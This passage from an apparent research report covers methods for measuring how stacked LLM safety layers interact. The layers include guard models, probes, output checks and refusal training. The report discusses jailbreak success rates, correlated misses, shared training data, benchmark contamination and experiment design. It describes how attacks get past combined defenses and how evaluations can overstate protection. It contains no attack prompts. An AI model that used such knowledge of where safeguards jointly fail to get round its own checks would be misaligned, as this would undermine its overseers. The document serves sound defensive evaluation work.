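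The guard model's results vary too little to be informative. Correlations for the 15 pairs without it ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the spread of 0.094 among the three control values. The typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. No pair could therefore be distinguished from two runs of the same attack with no layer on.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then measured each behavior's difficulty by how often the search succeeded against the bare model. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation of the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the correlation fell by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. They conclude that the contribution of difficulty depends on the target model. Part of the difference between the two drops may also come from a coarser measure of difficulty on Llama-2, where only 44 of 300 searches succeeded. At least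 56 of the 100 behaviors therefore had no successes (own arithmetic), so the adjustment treats them as equally hard.

The control needs several repeats. With two runs on Llama-2, the control value was 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run added values of 0.24 and 0.17, which lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs of layers exceeded that average.

The attack program can also be a common cause. In an earlier version of the experiment, searches against different layers used the same sequence of random numbers. If neither layer affected the search, both searches produced the same prompts, and the layers appeared to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed fixed this, but they gave searches against defended systems a head start. Those searches therefore still shared a starting point that the repeated control runs lacked, which could push the pairs slightly above the control.

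The two probes are the only layers in this stack trained on the same data. Their correlation was the highest, at 0.646, but exceeded the control by only 0.026. This comparison is a poor test of shared training because neither probe blocked any of the final prompts on Vicuna. Success or failure depended on the model's own answers, so the comparison was close to another repeat of the control.

The early-layer probe had also learned something other than harmfulness. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time, but it told two collections of harmless prompts apart 87% of the time. Any failures it shares with the other probe may partly reflect the topics or style of the training collections.

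### How layers come to share data

A company that pays testers to write attacks will probably use those prompts for more than one safety layer. It can train the model to refuse them, train a guard model to recognize them, and fit a probe to the activations they produce. If the testers wrote no attacks in a particular language, all three layers may miss attacks in that language.

Layers can also inherit the same weaknesses from a base model, the general language model that a developer trains further for a specific task. *TRACE* (2026) reports that the guard models Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B both started from Qwen3-8B. Their developers trained them on 1.19 million and 2.80 million examples respectively. Layers may also share weaknesses if the same language model labeled or wrote their training examples. *UniGuard* (2026) used an uncensored model to write some of its guard's training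 examples, and warns that these may reflect the biases of that model and of the source datasets.

Switching a layer off at runtime doesn't remove the effects of training data it shared with another layer. Suppose a guard model and the main model's refusal training used the same 10,000 prompts. With the guard model off, the main model still refuses what it learned to refuse from those prompts. The measured interaction therefore reflects both the similarity of the layers' mechanisms and their shared training examples, and testing more attacks can't separate the two.

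Shared data doesn't always make layers redundant. If the developer trains the guard model mainly on attacks that got past refusal training, the two layers could become more complementary.

### Correlated errors between models

Yang measured how often different kinds of layers miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents. The layers were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four chat models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked, and nobody adapted them to evade the layers.

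The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the measured 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Errors by another judge, from DeepSeek, correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as errors correlated between judges from the same vendor, so using a different vendor added little independence.

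Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. On another team's collection of cases, where every layer missed most of them, pairs made up of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for these factors. In one extreme case,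 a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

This measure doesn't work for guard models with only two possible verdicts, since two wrong verdicts on the same request are always identical. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that, for yes-or-no verdicts, reduces to

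similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two guard models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of requests. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, but they don't claim to know its cause. They also mention research showing that unlearning, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, works much like refusal training, although the developers of unlearning had proposed it as a complementary safeguard.

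A correlation between errors can also come from how a study defines error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models and lists overlapping training data as one possible cause. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0. If one forecaster always said 50% and another always said 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated because they faced the same outcomes. Part of the reported correlation therefore comes from the definition of error.

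None of these studies isolates training data, and adjusting for difficulty can hide its effect. Yang scored an action as difficult if other layers missed it. By this measure, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on which layers supplied the scores and how escalations to a human were counted. But if all the judges had the same gap in their training data, they would all miss the actions in that gap. The adjustment would then classify those actions as difficult and attribute the shared misses to difficulty instead of data.

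### When the test is in the training data

If the training data for both layers include the test prompts, the stack may look strong on the test but let many new attacks through. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the training collection for its Polish safety classifier contained the test and adversarial portions of a public benchmark. The overlap was discovered only when the sources were audited, and the paper excludes the benchmark from its results.

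*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while a Granite Guardian model lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on public benchmarks.

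The two groups of prompts aren't comparable enough to show contamination. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research, so they may be harder for any guard. The public group also seems to include several hundred harmless conversations, while nearly all the new prompts are harmful. This inference about the public group rests on Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy of 85.3%, which matches the average of its two scores weighted by 1,300 public and 145 new prompts (own arithmetic). A guard that never blocked anything would score about 40% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any contamination.

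In Yang's data, the text-matching rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that developers had used to tune or patch the rules, and 53% in a third collection. However, the third collection also covers cloud services and other areas that the rules weren't written for.

A partial remedy is to train on all but one dataset and test on the one left out, as *CorrectGuard* (2026) does with 13 public datasets. Datasets often contain examples copied from one another, so *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which uses the same method, also checks for near-duplicates across its 18 datasets.

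Finding similar items in the training and test data doesn't prove that the similarity affected the result. *StepGuard* (2026) retrained its guard for AI agents without the examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests. Performance didn't fall systematically, so the overlap in tools probably wasn't the main reason for the guard's good scores.

### Varying the training data

An experimenter can separate the effects of shared data from those of mechanism by retraining the layers. For example, with a guard model that checks requests and an output check, the experimenter can randomly divide one collection of attacks into two equal pools, then train both layers on the same pool in a shared stack and on different pools in a disjoint stack. All paraphrases of an attack should go into the same pool, and the base models, labeling method and amount of data should stay the same across stacks.

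The experimenter then tests each trained stack with neither layer, each layer alone and both layers, on two fixed sets of prompts. The familiar set draws equally from both pools, and the new set comes from a source that neither layer trained on. Suppose every attack succeeds against the bare model, and each layer misses 10% of the prompts it trained on and 50% of all others.

| Test prompts | Either layer alone | Both, shared pool | Both, different pools | Product rule |
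|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| New | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each layer misses 10% of the prompts it trained on and 50% of the others. In a shared stack, both layers trained on the same half of the prompts, so both miss 1% of that half and 25% of the other, or 13% overall. In a disjoint stack, the layers trained on opposite halves, so both miss 10% × 50% = 5%. The shared stack looks redundant and the disjoint one synergistic, although the layers' mechanisms and separate results are the same in both stacks. In percentage points, the interaction is +53 with shared data and +45 with disjoint data, so sharing raises it by 8 points.

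In this example, sharing training data makes no difference on the new prompts, so its effect is limited to attacks like those in the pools. If sharing also raised the interaction on new prompts, the shared examples would have given both layers a more general weakness. If layers trained on different pools still failed together more often than the product rule predicts, there would be other causes, such as attack difficulty, the base model or the layers' mechanisms.

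Testing the shared stack only on prompts from its own pool would show a miss rate of 1%, compared with 25% for new attacks.

A limited search of arXiv found no experiment that switches safety layers on and off both when they share training data and when they don't. The closest precedent is *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a paper about people whom several automated decision systems all treat badly. In tests of algorithmic fairness, training the systems on the same data reliably made such shared failures more common. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

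Splitting the training data between two layers needn't make either much worse. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guard model trained on 500 examples with written reasoning performed within 3% of one trained on the full set. But if the same language model wrote the reasoning for both parts of the data, its mistakes would still be a common cause of errors in the two layers.

### Counting trainings instead of cells

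Suppose an experimenter builds four stacks, training new models for each, two with training data shared between layers and two with disjoint data. Testing each stack in four configurations on two sets of prompts gives eight run-time conditions per stack, or 32 cells in all, but the experiment has only four independent training runs. Adding attack prompts would make the measurements of those four stacks more precise without showing how much the result would vary if the developer trained the layers again.

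Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farming experiments where a treatment such as irrigation may apply to a whole field while others vary between small plots within it. Here, each trained stack corresponds to a field and its eight run-time conditions to the plots. The analysis needs separate estimates of the noise between trainings and the noise within them.

The usual split-plot model gives each training run a random shift that affects all its cells equally. That is wrong for safety layers, because retraining a guard model can change its effect and its overlap with the output check, but not the results when the guard model is off. An equal shift would cancel out of the difference of differences, so software that fits this model could report a much too narrow interval for the effect of sharing.

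A simple way to avoid this is to calculate one interaction for each trained stack and treat those values as the data. Suppose the familiar prompts give these results:

| Training data | First training | Second training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +57 | +49 | +53 |
| Disjoint | +47 | +43 | +45 |

The difference is again 8 points. With 1,000 attempts in each cell, treating all attempts as independent would give a 95% interval of about +4 to +12. The interval calculated from the four interactions is much wider, −11 to +27, because there are only two trainings of each kind. If repeated trainings usually varied this much, detecting an 8-point effect with 80% power would take about six trainings of each kind.

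An experimenter can test whether sharing matters more on familiar prompts by subtracting each stack's interaction on new prompts from its interaction on familiar ones, then comparing this difference between the shared and disjoint stacks.

Reusing the trained models can reduce the amount of training needed. The experimenter trains one guard model and one output check on each pool, then combines them in all four ways. Each model appears in one shared and one disjoint stack, so differences in the strength of individual models cancel. However, the four stacks provide only one estimate of the effect of sharing, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure with new random splits of the collection and count each split as one observation.

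Both layers in this example can only block, so one log of their verdicts is enough to work out the results for every configuration of a trained stack, and training takes nearly all the computation. Probes would be a good place to start, because fitting a small classifier to stored activations takes far less computation than training a guard model. An experimenter could fit probes dozens of times, but would need to choose attacks that the probes sometimes block.

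## Turning estimates into decisions and claims

The operator of a stack has to decide which layers to keep, whatever causes them to interact. Each decision depends on a particular comparison, which often doesn't include the interaction.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

A company needs to know a layer's effect in the full stack to decide whether to remove it, and in the stack it already runs to decide whether to add it. The table shows both decisions for Yingyan He's building-regulations assistant, based on the share of poisoned questions answered correctly.

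| Decision | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the generation layer from the full stack | 16.7% | 84.3% |
| Remove the retrieval layer from the full stack | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Remove the graph and generation layers together | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Add the generation layer to retrieval alone | 85.6% | 19.4% |
| Replace retrieval alone with the graph layer alone | 85.6% | 44.9% |

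Each row compares two configurations, which takes far fewer attempts than estimating an interaction. With rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference between two configurations takes about 784 attempts in total, compared with 3,136 for a 10-point interaction (own arithmetic).

The interaction matters when the company makes more than one change. In the full stack, the retrieval layer adds only 9.7 points to accuracy, so an engineer might remove it along with the harmful generation layer. But without the generation layer, retrieval adds 39.4 points, so removing both leaves accuracy at 44.9%, compared with 84.3% if only the generation layer is removed.

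Measuring again after every change prevents this mistake but can still miss the best stack. A step-by-step search works well if a component never helps more in a larger set than in a smaller one. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, none of them safety layers, and found 183 violations of that condition. It concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable.

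### Sharing credit among layers

To divide a stack's total effect among its layers, for example to compare each layer's contribution with its cost, people usually use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A layer's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that layer is added, taken over every possible order of adding the layers one at a time.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses this rule to divide credit among language models that work together, and lists four conditions that no other rule satisfies all at once. The shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes any result gets nothing, and when several games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

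Three layers have six orders. Retrieval comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after the graph layer and once after the generation layer. In correct answers out of 216, the Shapley values are

retrieval: (2 × 94 + 85 + 32 + 2 × 21) / 6 = +57.8

graph: (2 × 6 − 3 + 5 − 2 × 6) / 6 = +0.3

generation: (−2 × 81 − 82 − 143 − 2 × 146) / 6 = −113.2

The table gives these in percentage points beside the other ways of describing each layer (own arithmetic).

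| Layer | Shapley value | Main effect | Effect alone | Effect in the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +26.8 | +26.9 | +43.5 | +9.7 |
| Graph | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Generation | −52.4 | −52.3 | −37.5 | −67.6 |
| Sum | −25.5 | −25.2 | +8.8 | −60.6 |

The full stack lowers accuracy by 25.5 points, and only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to that change. They are close to the main effects here because there are few layers. With seven layers, a layer's effect alone and its effect when added to the other six each get a weight of 1/7 in the Shapley value, but only 1/64 in the main effect.

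Retrieval's share of +26.8 points doesn't match its effect in any configuration, so a company can't use it to predict what will happen if it adds or removes the layer. The shares also depend on which outcome is measured. For attack success, retrieval gets −9.3 points, the graph layer +0.2 and the generation layer −6.7 (own arithmetic). This gives the generation layer 43% of the credit for stopping attacks, although it stopped them by refusing most questions.

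Ranking layers by their shares can also lead to the wrong choice of layers. Suppose attack success is 80% with no layers. Layers A and B each stop the same 40 points of attacks, and C stops a different 15. The Shapley values for A, B and C are −20, −20 and −15, so a company that can deploy only two layers might pick A and B, which would leave attack success at 40%, when A and C would lower it to 25%. For this reason, *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), which calculates Shapley values for attacks used to improve a defense, treats ranking individual attacks and choosing the best set of a given size as separate problems.

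### Telling redundancy from interference

In the original two-layer example, the four success rates (80% with no layers, 50% with the safety prompt, 40% with the output check and 38% with both) could come from either redundancy or interference. To find out which, the experimenter runs the same attempts against all four configurations and records each result. The table shows two invented logs, sorting the 800 attempts that succeed against the system with no layers by which layers stop them when used alone.

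| Stopped alone by | Log 1: attempts | Log 1: succeed with both on | Log 2: attempts | Log 2: succeed with both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 380 | 380 | 250 | 250 |
| Safety prompt only | 20 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Output check only | 120 | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Both layers | 280 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 380 | 800 | 380 |

Both logs produce the same four attack success rates. Log 1 shows pure redundancy, because every attack that either layer stops alone is also stopped when both are on. Log 2 shows interference, because 130 attacks that the check stops alone succeed when the prompt is also on. Removing the prompt would raise attack success by 2 percentage points in either case. But only log 2 has interference to fix, and an engineer who made the check catch those 130 attacks with the prompt on could reduce attack success to 25%.

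Some attempts will switch between being stopped and getting through by chance, so the experimenter should run the check alone a second time and count the attempts it stops only in the first run. Only the excess over that count is evidence of interference.

If a production log records only the first layer to block each request, then when several layers would have blocked the same request, the earliest one gets all the credit. The log also needs to include the main model, which can refuse requests on its own. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates a guardrail's refusals from the model's own and finds that, in one realistic setting, the guardrail accounted for only 41–45% of the protection credited to it.

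The log should include answers that a layer withheld. Yingyan He's generation layer saved every answer it withheld. Grading those answers would directly measure how many correct ones the layer suppressed. Suppressing correct answers is the suspected cause of the layer's interaction with retrieval.

### Testing many interactions

Seven layers have 120 possible interactions of all orders (2⁷ − 7 − 1), 21 of which are pairwise. If every true interaction is zero on the chosen scale, testing each at the 5% level will produce about six false positives, including about one among the 21 pairs. The probability of at least one false positive in 21 independent tests is 66%. Testing the pairs against three attackers on two outcomes raises the number of pairwise tests from 21 to 126.

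The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Yingyan He used Holm's version for seven planned tests, so the first threshold was 0.05 / 7 = 0.0071. In one test, the attack on text passages succeeded on more questions than the attack on the graph, contrary to his prediction. The p-value in that direction was 0.031, which would be significant for a single test but not after the correction.

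Correcting for tests of all 21 pairs nearly doubles the number of attempts needed to detect a given interaction (own arithmetic). Naming a few important pairs before the first run and correcting only for those takes fewer attempts, and the remaining pairs can be treated as hypotheses to test on new behaviors. Estimates chosen because they are large also tend to be too large. If all 21 true interactions are zero and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest estimate will average almost +6 points (own arithmetic).

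Repeated runs create the same problem when an experimenter tests each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that reporting the smallest of three p-values roughly triples the false positive rate, so they ran a single test on the pooled results of their three repeats.

### Showing that two layers are independent

A small experiment will usually find no significant interaction, whether or not one exists. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair of layers from repeated attacks on the bare model, but they added that this was "not a claim that the members are independent".

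An experimenter can use an equivalence test to support a claim that safety layers act independently. Before the first run, the experimenter sets a margin, the largest departure from independence that wouldn't matter in practice. The test then has to rule out larger departures in both directions.

Independence here means the product rule. With rates of 80%, 50% and 40% for no layers and each layer alone, it predicts 25% for the pair. Suppose the company would accept up to 30%, so the margin is 5 points, and the experiment measures 27%. The gap is

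measured rate − p₁ × p₂ / p₀ = 27 − 25 = +2 points

If each configuration gets its own n attempts, the standard error of this gap is about 0.61/√n, including the uncertainty in the prediction. With 1,600 attempts per configuration, that is 1.5 points. The gap is 3 points below the upper margin (2.0 standard errors) and 7 points above the lower one (4.6 standard errors). Both distances exceed the 1.645 standard errors required for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the layers pass. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margins.

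| Attempts per configuration | 95% interval for the gap | Significant difference from independence? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −6.4 to +10.4 | no | −5.1 to +9.1 | no |
| 1,600 | −1.0 to +5.0 | no | −0.5 to +4.5 | yes |
| 5,000 | +0.3 to +3.7 | yes | +0.6 to +3.4 | yes |

With 200 attempts, the experiment supports neither conclusion. With 5,000, it shows that the layers are not exactly independent, but that the dependence is too small to matter to this company. If the attempts are grouped, the interval should come from resampling whole groups instead of from this formula.

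A margin of 5 percentage points would be useless when only 1% of attacks succeed. The experimenter could instead set a margin for the ratio of the measured rate to the predicted rate, such as 0.8 to 1.25.

If harm in only one direction matters, a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test is enough. Yingyan He's retrieval layer passed such a test for accuracy on unpoisoned questions with a margin of 5 points. It passed by only 0.36 points, or about half of one question out of 150. It would have failed with a margin of 4 points, so the test would have been meaningless if the margin had been chosen after seeing the result.

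### What would refute the claim

The same interval can refute a claim if the claim includes a specific size. The table uses a 5-point margin and the 90% interval for the measured rate minus the product-rule prediction.

| Claim | Result that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The layers are independent within 5 points | whole interval between −5 and +5 | whole interval above +5 or below −5 |
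| The layers have a synergy of at least 5 points | whole interval below −5 | whole interval above −5 |
| The layers protect at least 5 points less than predicted | whole interval above +5 | whole interval below +5 |

An interval that crosses a limit is inconclusive. In the example above, 1,600 attempts per configuration are enough to support independence and refute the other two claims, but 200 are too few to support or refute any of the three.

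A claim about all attacks is easier to refute than a claim about one particular attack, because a single counterexample is enough. For example, the claim that two layers are independent against all jailbreaks is false if one method gets past both far more often than it would if they were independent. A claim about mechanism can be tested separately. Suppose two filters face fixed prompts and someone says that one helps the other detect attacks. If the logs show that neither filter's verdicts change when the other is added, that explanation is wrong, even if the pair blocks more attacks than the product rule predicts.

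When attack success is near zero in every configuration, hardly any result could count against the claim, so the experiment can't support it. Yingyan He's thesis ends with a list of outcomes that would have overturned its conclusions. One is an adaptive attacker getting past the defenses. According to the thesis, this possibility remains open because the attacker it tested never used feedback from the classifier. Writing such a list before the experiment would expose gaps like this in time to close them.

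### What to report

Anyone who wants to check or reuse the result needs the following information.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Configurations | Every configuration run, with its successes and attempts, including runs that failed or were dropped |
| Meaning of "off" | What happened to the inputs the layer would have judged, and which system states count as a block |
| Order | The sequence of layers, and which text or activations each one reads |
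| Scale | The main scale and no-interaction prediction, with the date of that choice |
| Attackers and budgets | Each method, its knowledge of the stack, its number of attempts or candidates, and whether it searched again for each configuration |
| Data overlap | Training examples, base models and labeling models that layers share, and any overlap with the test prompts |
| False refusals | The rate for every configuration on the same harmless requests, along with the share answered correctly |
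| Intervals | The method, the grouping of attempts, the number of tests and any equivalence margin |

For a layer that receives only some of the traffic, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend reporting the share of attacks among its inputs, the number of inputs it could release, and how many of those are harmless. They recommend giving the results for both constant verdicts beside the effect of deleting any layer. These additions take only two extra runs, but they found no report of the mix of attacks and harmless inputs reaching a later layer for any of the 19 defenses they examined.

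### When to test again

A new main model calls for a new test, even if every layer stays the same. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as control-room operators. Switching on the same set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails respond to structured output such as action requests, while the Claude model more often wrote ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails didn't help the Claude model, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them on. *More Is Not Always Better* likewise found that interference between agent components reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

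The model can change without any action by the company that uses it. From September 10, 2026, DeepSeek served a newer model under the model name that Yingyan He's assistant called. Reports should therefore give the model version and the dates of the runs.

A new kind of attack or a change to a layer's training data, threshold, position or rule for handling doubtful requests also requires a retest. A change in the mix of requests requires retesting at least false refusals. For a stack of k layers, rerunning the full stack and the stack with each layer removed in turn takes k + 1 runs and shows whether the removal decisions still hold. If the interaction between two layers influenced a decision, all four on/off combinations of those layers need to be rerun.

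Part of this can run automatically whenever engineers change the code. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose a check that flags a layer if it does no better than a constant verdict. They tried it on a simulated system with deliberate faults, including one where the layer's "benign" verdicts no longer released anything. The check detected that fault in all 42 test settings. Comparing overall accuracy with the previous version detected it in 20 (own count), and monitoring the classifier's accuracy detected it in none, because the classifier hadn't changed. When the fault was in the classifier, monitoring it directly worked better than the check, so engineers need both the check and classifier monitoring.
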